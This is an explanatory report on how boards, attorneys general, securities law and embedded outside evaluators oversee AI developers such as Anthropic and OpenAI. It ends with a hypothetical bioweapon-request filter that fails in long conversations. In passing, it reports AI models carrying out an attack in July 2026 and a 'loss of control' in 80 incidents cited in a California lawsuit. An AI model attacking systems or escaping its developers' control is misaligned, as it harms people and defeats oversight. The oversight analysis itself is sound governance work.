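Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company materially affects. Under Delaware's statute, however, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone hurt by a model might sue the company for the injury, but can't sue the directors for how they balanced those interests.

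Only stockholders can bring such a case, and only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would be $30 billion, so going public greatly lowered the threshold. The public benefit corporation that OpenAI's Foundation controls was not listed when it took its present form in October 2025. The Foundation's 26% share was then worth $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025), which implies that 2% of the company was worth about $10 billion. If OpenAI lists its shares, a moderately large pension fund could bring a case that previously only a few of its biggest investors could bring.

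A suit over the balancing duty would still be hard to win. Directors meet the duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts and not one that every sensible person would reject. If a director with no personal interest fails to balance properly, that does not count as bad faith when determining liability, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Stockholders with enough shares to sue might well do so because the board was too cautious and cost them money. The 2% ownership requirement applies only to suits over the balancing duty, so a stockholder with far fewer shares can still bring an ordinary oversight claim.

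If a lawsuit is too difficult, stockholders might try to vote the directors out. At Anthropic, they can't remove the directors whom the Trust elects, and the founders hold just over half the votes for the other directors. Some of Anthropic's strategic partners hold non-voting stock.

The Trust can remove its own appointees, but few people can hold the Trust to account. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders that have held enough stock for long enough. Because the Trust is a "purpose trust", set up to pursue a goal rather than to benefit particular people, it has no beneficiary who can sue the trustees for neglecting humanity's interests. The founders and investors whom the Trust is supposed to restrain are therefore the main people who can enforce the agreement.

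Formal power to remove an executive may also matter less than how much the company needs that person. In February 2016, Blue Bell's board voted to stop Paul Kruse, whose family had long run the company, from being both chairman and chief executive. He threatened to resign as chief executive, and the board voted again and gave him back both jobs. Only two directors stuck to the original decision. An AI developer's directors could face the same threat from a founder whom investors and researchers would follow if he left.

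### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a nonprofit with no stockholders, so its members don't face oversight claims from the company's investors in the usual way. But under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

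The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure when they wrote to its board in September 2025 about the deaths of several young people who had used its chatbot. They called the deaths "unacceptable" and said their offices would require and enforce the safe deployment of AI, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). The next month, they agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments from the company.

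The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains several terms on the safety committee besides its power to halt a release:

- The company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security, and must send the contract to the attorney general.
- On these matters, the committee and the company's own directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.
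- The committee's chair receives everything regularly shared with the company's directors, plus anything else they receive about the safety of AI.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

OpenAI's rule on stockholders' interests is much stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who must weigh profit against safety. If a three-month delay would cost OpenAI $2 billion, its directors cannot count that as a reason to release a model with a serious safety problem. They could argue that falling behind would harm the mission because a less careful rival would lead the field. A court would find it hard to distinguish that argument from a commercial one.

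The approval right could also be very strong, because a launch might have to wait for the committee's consent. But the memorandum requires only that the contract exist and follow earlier practice, and it does not define an "effective" approval right.

Some of the supervision terms are oddly weak. OpenAI must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, including moving its headquarters out of the state. The memorandum also requires advance notice of a reduction in the safety committee's authority, but doesn't specify how many days. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The safety committee has no scheduled meetings with the office.

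Independence is another weak point, because the same people can sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. The Delaware Department of Justice required only that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. Directors who serve on both must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. OpenAI did not answer questions from the news site CalMatters about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, KPBS reported. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

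Weissman may be right, but a confidential committee could have imposed its values without leaving public evidence. The attorneys general are better placed to find out, and California can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI also can't end the agreement without the state's consent. But the agreement requires only that the committee have the power to stop a release, not that it use it. If its directors approved every model after a ten-minute discussion, OpenAI might not have broken any term. An attorney general would then have to argue that the directors had neglected their duties to the nonprofit, which is much harder to prove than a missing notice.

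It is hard to know how far either office has pressed OpenAI since then, because the quarterly meetings are private and the memorandum does not require anyone to publish what happens in them. The attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026 would have been an obvious subject for the next meeting.

### Securities regulators and employees

A developer that sells shares to the public also answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can demand internal documents and punish companies and directors for misleading investors. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg $1 million, over assurances they gave investors after the 737 MAX crashes. The SEC's case did not address how the board had overseen the plane.

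Investors can use securities law as well. If a prospectus contains an important false statement, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the directors without proving bad faith. The directors then have to show that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true. If a developer's prospectus said that a board committee reviewed every major release, but the committee had never met, investors would have a much easier case to win than an oversight claim. Companies can avoid this liability by promising less, so the rule mainly encourages accurate but rather vague descriptions of what their boards do.

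Employees know far more than regulators or investors about how a company tests its models. An engineer could report a faulty test of a model's weapons risks to the directors through the channel that California requires, or to a state attorney general. If she thinks the company has misled investors, she could also go to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions over $1 million. She would not qualify for an award by reporting a dangerous model that the company has described honestly.

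An employee who speaks up at an AI developer may risk more than she would at most companies, because much of her wealth could be in the company's shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public.

An employee's report can also strengthen the other forms of accountability. Once it is in the board's papers, as California's rules should ensure, the directors can't easily claim that nobody told them, and a stockholder is more likely to obtain it than to obtain an email between two engineers.

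### Investigations of AI developers' boards in 2026

Stockholders usually demand company records in private, so a stockholder may spend months preparing a case against an AI developer's directors before anyone else hears of it. Congressional investigations are more visible. According to Lau and colleagues, the incoming Democratic majorities have indicated that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Committees can subpoena a board's minutes and question directors in public, but they can't fine or remove directors.

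The most direct challenge to a board was at Nvidia and was unrelated to model safety. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, during a scandal with national security implications, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. Five days later, the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had reinstated him after President Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so. Senator Chuck Schumer has promised that Democrats will investigate the administration and Nvidia's leadership.

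Nvidia has no controlling founder, so its directors should have been unusually free to decide. They may have had good commercial reasons to change their minds, since the company lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang left. But a government that can persuade a board to take back a chief executive might also persuade one to release or withhold a model. Many AI developers depend on federal contracts, export licenses or goodwill, so their directors would find it hard to refuse an official, even one with no legal power to order them to act.

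## How can external oversight be arranged so that boards keep doing their part?

Directors usually face lawsuits and angry stockholders only after something has gone wrong. A legislature, or the board itself, could also decide in advance who is told when an outsider finds a fault, who has to reply and what becomes public. The table compares five such arrangements by the weakness each addresses.

| Arrangement | Weakness it addresses | Existing example | Main risk |
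|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors report directly to the committee | Directors see only what managers choose to show them | Audit committees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | The company still pays the auditor |
| Directors answer serious findings in writing | Nobody acts on a finding | Banks' replies to their supervisors | Paperwork takes up the directors' time |
| A named person is responsible for each risk | Everyone assumes that someone else checked | Britain's Senior Managers Regime | People concentrate on protecting themselves |
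| Penalties rise when outsiders find what the company missed | Directors leave the search to the regulator | Lower fines for American companies that police themselves | The company tries to limit what outsiders find |
| The committee publishes its decisions | The committee approves everything | Audit committees' reports to stockholders | Standard wording that reveals nothing |

### Auditors who work for the committee

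In 2000, the year before it collapsed, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. An auditor in that position has a lot to lose by annoying the client's executives. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore requires the audit committee of a listed company's board, made up of independent directors, to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The act also bars the auditor from selling the company certain other services, such as bookkeeping.

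Section 404 of the Act added a requirement for annual reports on internal controls, the checks meant to keep a company's accounts accurate. Managers must assess these controls, and at larger companies the auditor must give its own opinion on them.

Economists disagree about whether the reports are worth their cost. Iliev (2010) compared small companies on either side of the size threshold at which section 404 first applied. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but compliance lowered their market value overall. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) studied small companies that must assess their own controls but don't need an auditor's opinion on them. They estimated that this exemption saved the companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but cost them $719 million in earnings, because some left weak controls unfixed. Both results could be right, since Iliev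 measured the cost of the company's assessment and the auditor's opinion together, in the expensive early years, and the later study measured only the effect of skipping the auditor's opinion.

The reports also miss a lot. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had admitted the weakness at the time. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean audit opinion two weeks before the bank failed. An audit checks whether the accounts are accurate, not whether customers might all withdraw their money at once.

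At an AI developer, a similar rule would let the safety committee choose the evaluator, agree on the scope and fee, and hear the results without executives in the room. Managers could no longer soften a bad result before it reached the committee. However, an evaluator that wanted another contract would still have a reason to go easy on the developer. Legislators could weaken that incentive by funding AI evaluators through a levy. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect auditors, has drawn most of its money from fees that listed companies must pay, so no single company can punish it by withholding payment.

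### The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains the main reason. Outsiders used to test models shortly before release, and those tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

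Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

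Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the clearest link between an external assessor and a board. Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI over access or redactions to executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can raise other concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. This is close to what an audit committee gets from an auditor. However, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access, whereas an audit committee would normally settle such terms itself. It is less clear what Anthropic's directors or its Trust will receive from METR.

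The evaluators have negotiated some protection for what they publish. Transluce controls its own report and will list the requests that OpenAI declined, but it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. This is a serious gap, because the risks that worry Christiano most would arise inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information but not of a finding simply because it is unfavorable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

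Both developers can also use the time before publication to fix problems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles give developers time to do this. The delay is sensible for a dangerous flaw, but a company could also use it to make an embarrassing report look out of date.

Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but it has a business relationship to lose. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that AI developers should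 not embed firms with significant commercial ties of this kind.

Even evaluators without such ties belong to a small field. Of the people who worked with Marta Ziosi on the Carnegie Endowment's report about California's law, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives developers' incident reports. Sarbanes-Oxley makes some auditors wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a company they audited. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods.

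Many researchers think OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. In September, Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR's assessment is narrower than the one it had proposed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

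Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, engineers who read about this will probably be more reluctant to tell an evaluator that a test was too easy.

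The teams are small as well. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* noted that METR has six people at Anthropic, while large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He works for a firm that sells security services, but the comparison is fair. Six people will have to leave most of the company's work unexamined, and a committee that is reassured by their presence should know which parts they don't examine.

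It is too early to tell how directors will respond. Transluce's pilot was due to begin in early December and Apollo's will last four months, so their reports should appear in 2027. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its promises under the White House accord. It also reports that California sued the company in the same week over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. If that case reaches the exchange of evidence, it may reveal more about what the safety committee knew than the assessors are allowed to publish.

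METR (2026) set one encouraging precedent when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. Readers could therefore see how METR's assessment had changed, which they usually can't when a company fixes a report before publishing it.

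### Findings that directors have to answer

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. This happened at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved warnings. One remedy is to require the committee to reply in writing to each serious finding by a fixed date. The reply would name the repair, the deadline and the person responsible, or explain why the directors disagree.

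Replying to every finding could easily overload the directors. If an evaluator sends 60 findings a year and each reply takes half an hour, a committee that works 40 hours a year has only ten hours left for everything else.

The Federal Reserve had a similar problem with banks. In 2017, it concluded that directors of large banks were spending a lot of time on supervisors' demands that had little to do with their core job, and that its own guidance had blurred the difference between directors and managers. In February 2021, it issued new guidance for bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. Under this guidance, managers run the bank, while directors should set the company's strategy and limits on risk, tell managers what information the board needs, hold managers accountable, protect the independence of risk staff and internal audit, and keep the board capable. An earlier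 draft would have sent most supervisory findings to managers, and to directors only if the board was the problem or managers had failed to act.

There doesn't seem to be good evidence that the guidance improved boards. Silicon Valley Bank's parent was large enough for the guidance to apply and still had a passive board, though that is only one bank.

This division of work is still worth copying. A missing entry in a test log could go to managers only, while a broken safeguard would go to managers and directors on the same day. The evaluator should decide which findings are serious, because executives could otherwise keep a finding from the board by calling it minor.

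This division also helps with the objection that regulators will end up running the company, because an agency can require directors to answer a question without telling them what the answer should be. But officials who read the replies may let the company know which answers they prefer, and a cautious board may do what the officials want.

### One person who is responsible

When a committee is responsible for a decision, each director can assume that another has checked the details. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, tries to prevent this. Each senior manager needs the regulators' approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime also covers the chairs of a bank's board and of its risk and audit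 committees, but not most other outside directors.

What happened at TSB, a British bank, resembles a badly prepared AI release. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB had properly assessed whether its main supplier was ready. A review that TSB commissioned from a law firm criticized the directors for not questioning a revised timetable closely enough.

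About 95% of the firms that Britain's banking regulator surveyed in 2020 said the regime had improved people's behavior. That is weak evidence, because firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. Fines for individual managers have also been rare, and the regime creates a lot of paperwork. In July 2025, the government proposed reforms intended to halve the burden on firms.

An AI developer could make one executive responsible for the quality of its weapons tests and the committee's chair responsible for ensuring that the directors consider every serious finding. A fine like Abarca's would do little to deter a founder with billions of dollars in shares, so a ban from the industry would probably matter more. But the threat of a ban could also lead a professor who chairs a safety committee part-time to resign rather than risk her career over a test she didn't run, and her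 replacement might accept the job because he doesn't understand the risk.

### Penalties and published decisions

A penalty for flaws that only outsiders catch would give directors a reason to keep looking. In the worked example, a large enough penalty stopped the board from cutting back at all. American law more often offers a discount for self-policing. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a convicted organization can get a lower fine if it reported its own offense or had an effective compliance program. But the US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of almost 5,000 organizations sentenced over three decades had received the reduction for such a program. Prosecutors may decline to charge companies that have good programs, so the incentive is probably stronger than that figure suggests.

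The bigger problem at an AI developer is that a company penalized for every fault an evaluator finds will want the evaluator to find fewer. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access, so adding penalties to the current arrangement might lead it to refuse. Penalties make sense only where a law guarantees evaluators access. They should also be lower if the company had already recorded the fault and begun to fix it, because otherwise managers would have a reason not to record it.

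Publishing the committee's decisions would be easier. A committee could report each year how many releases it considered, how many it delayed or changed, and how often its members disagreed. Even that would tell the public more than it now knows about OpenAI's committee.

Longer reports wouldn't necessarily be better. American audit committees have published annual reports for about 25 years, stating that they discussed the accounts with managers and auditors and recommended including the accounts in the company's annual report. The wording hardly differs between companies, so investors learn very little. Directors might also speak less freely if they expect their words to be published. Waiting a few months and publishing a summary of the board's reasons instead of a transcript would reduce this problem.

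### A serious fault ten days before release

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on Thursday, 18 March 2027. Ten days earlier, an embedded evaluator discovers that the filter meant to block requests for help with biological weapons reads only the last few messages of a conversation. It blocks 98% of these requests in short conversations but only 40% in long ones. The company had tested only short conversations. Its committee has the power to delay a release.

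| Date | What happens | What remains on record |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | The evaluator tells the head of testing, the executive responsible for biological risk, the head of internal audit and the committee's chair | A dated finding with examples |
| 9 March | The company's engineers reproduce the fault | Their confirmation, or their reasons for doubting it |
| 10 March | The committee meets the evaluator alone, then the executives | The directors' questions and the answers |
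| 11 March | The committee forbids the release until the filter blocks 95% of the requests in long conversations | A written order with a reason |
| 16 March | The evaluator tests the repaired filter, which blocks 91% | The new result |
| 17 March | The committee postpones the release to 1 April | The decision and any dissent |
| 30 March | The filter blocks 97%, and the committee clears the release | The result and the approval |
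| July | The company publishes a summary | A public account of the fault and the delay |

The public hears last because an early announcement would show people how to get around the filter. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* likewise provides for warning the developer about serious security flaws before publication when this is likely to reduce harm.

The directors don't need to understand the filter's code on 10 March, but they do need to ask:

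- Does a model that people already use have the same fault?
- Why did the company's own test miss it, and what else did the company conclude from that test?
- Did anyone at the company know, and if so, whom did they tell?
- What result would show that the repair works, and who will run that test?
- What was the evaluator unable to check?

The first question may be more urgent than the release itself. If last year's model uses the same filter, delaying the new one doesn't protect the public. The committee should then have the old model's filter repaired or its long conversations restricted that same day.

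If the committee could only advise, as OpenAI's could at first, its order of 11 March would be a recommendation. The chair would have to get the full board to meet and vote within a week, and the chief executive would probably argue for the original date.

Executives would reasonably object that all this is slow. If the model would earn $50 million a week, a two-week delay could cost up to $100 million, although some customers would buy it later. False alarms would cost money too, which is why the engineers get a day to check the finding. But most of the delay comes from finding the fault so late. An evaluator who had worked with the team since January might have found it early enough to repair without any delay.

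### The same fault after the government approves

Now suppose Congress has made government testing compulsory, as the American AI Security Act would. On Friday, 5 March, officials tell the company that they found no serious danger. They used short conversations to test how much the model knows about biological weapons, but didn't test the filter in long ones.

The committee could stop looking at any of several points. On 5 March, the chair might cancel the meeting planned for 10 March because its main subject was the risk the government has just reviewed. When the evaluator reports the fault on 8 March, the head of testing might describe it as a detail of something officials have already cleared. The directors might then expect the evaluator to explain why the government was wrong, although the two results don't conflict. On 16 March, a filter that blocks 91% of requests might seem good enough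 because an approval is already on file, and the model would go on sale two days later. Of every 1,000 such requests in long conversations, 90 would get past the filter, compared with 30 if the committee had waited for the better repair.

No director in this story has to be lazy or dishonest. Each step would look reasonable in the minutes.

A few simple rules would make boards more likely to keep doing their part. Officials could send their results directly to the relevant board committee, with a list of what they did not test, and the directors would have to record who had checked each of those gaps. At OpenAI, Christiano could help if his recusals permit. The law could also state that official approval is no defense for a fault that officials never looked for, which would be consistent with the Boeing ruling on the 737 MAX's certification.

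The committee could also write down its own provisional decision before it opens the government's result. If the directors had planned to delay the release on 4 March but then approved it, they would have to explain why a test of something else changed their minds. They could evade this rule by writing something vague, so the decision should state a date and list conditions.

An agency could go further and send an official to the committee's meetings. That would make it harder for the directors to cancel a meeting or ignore a finding, but they might then wait to hear the official's view before forming their own.
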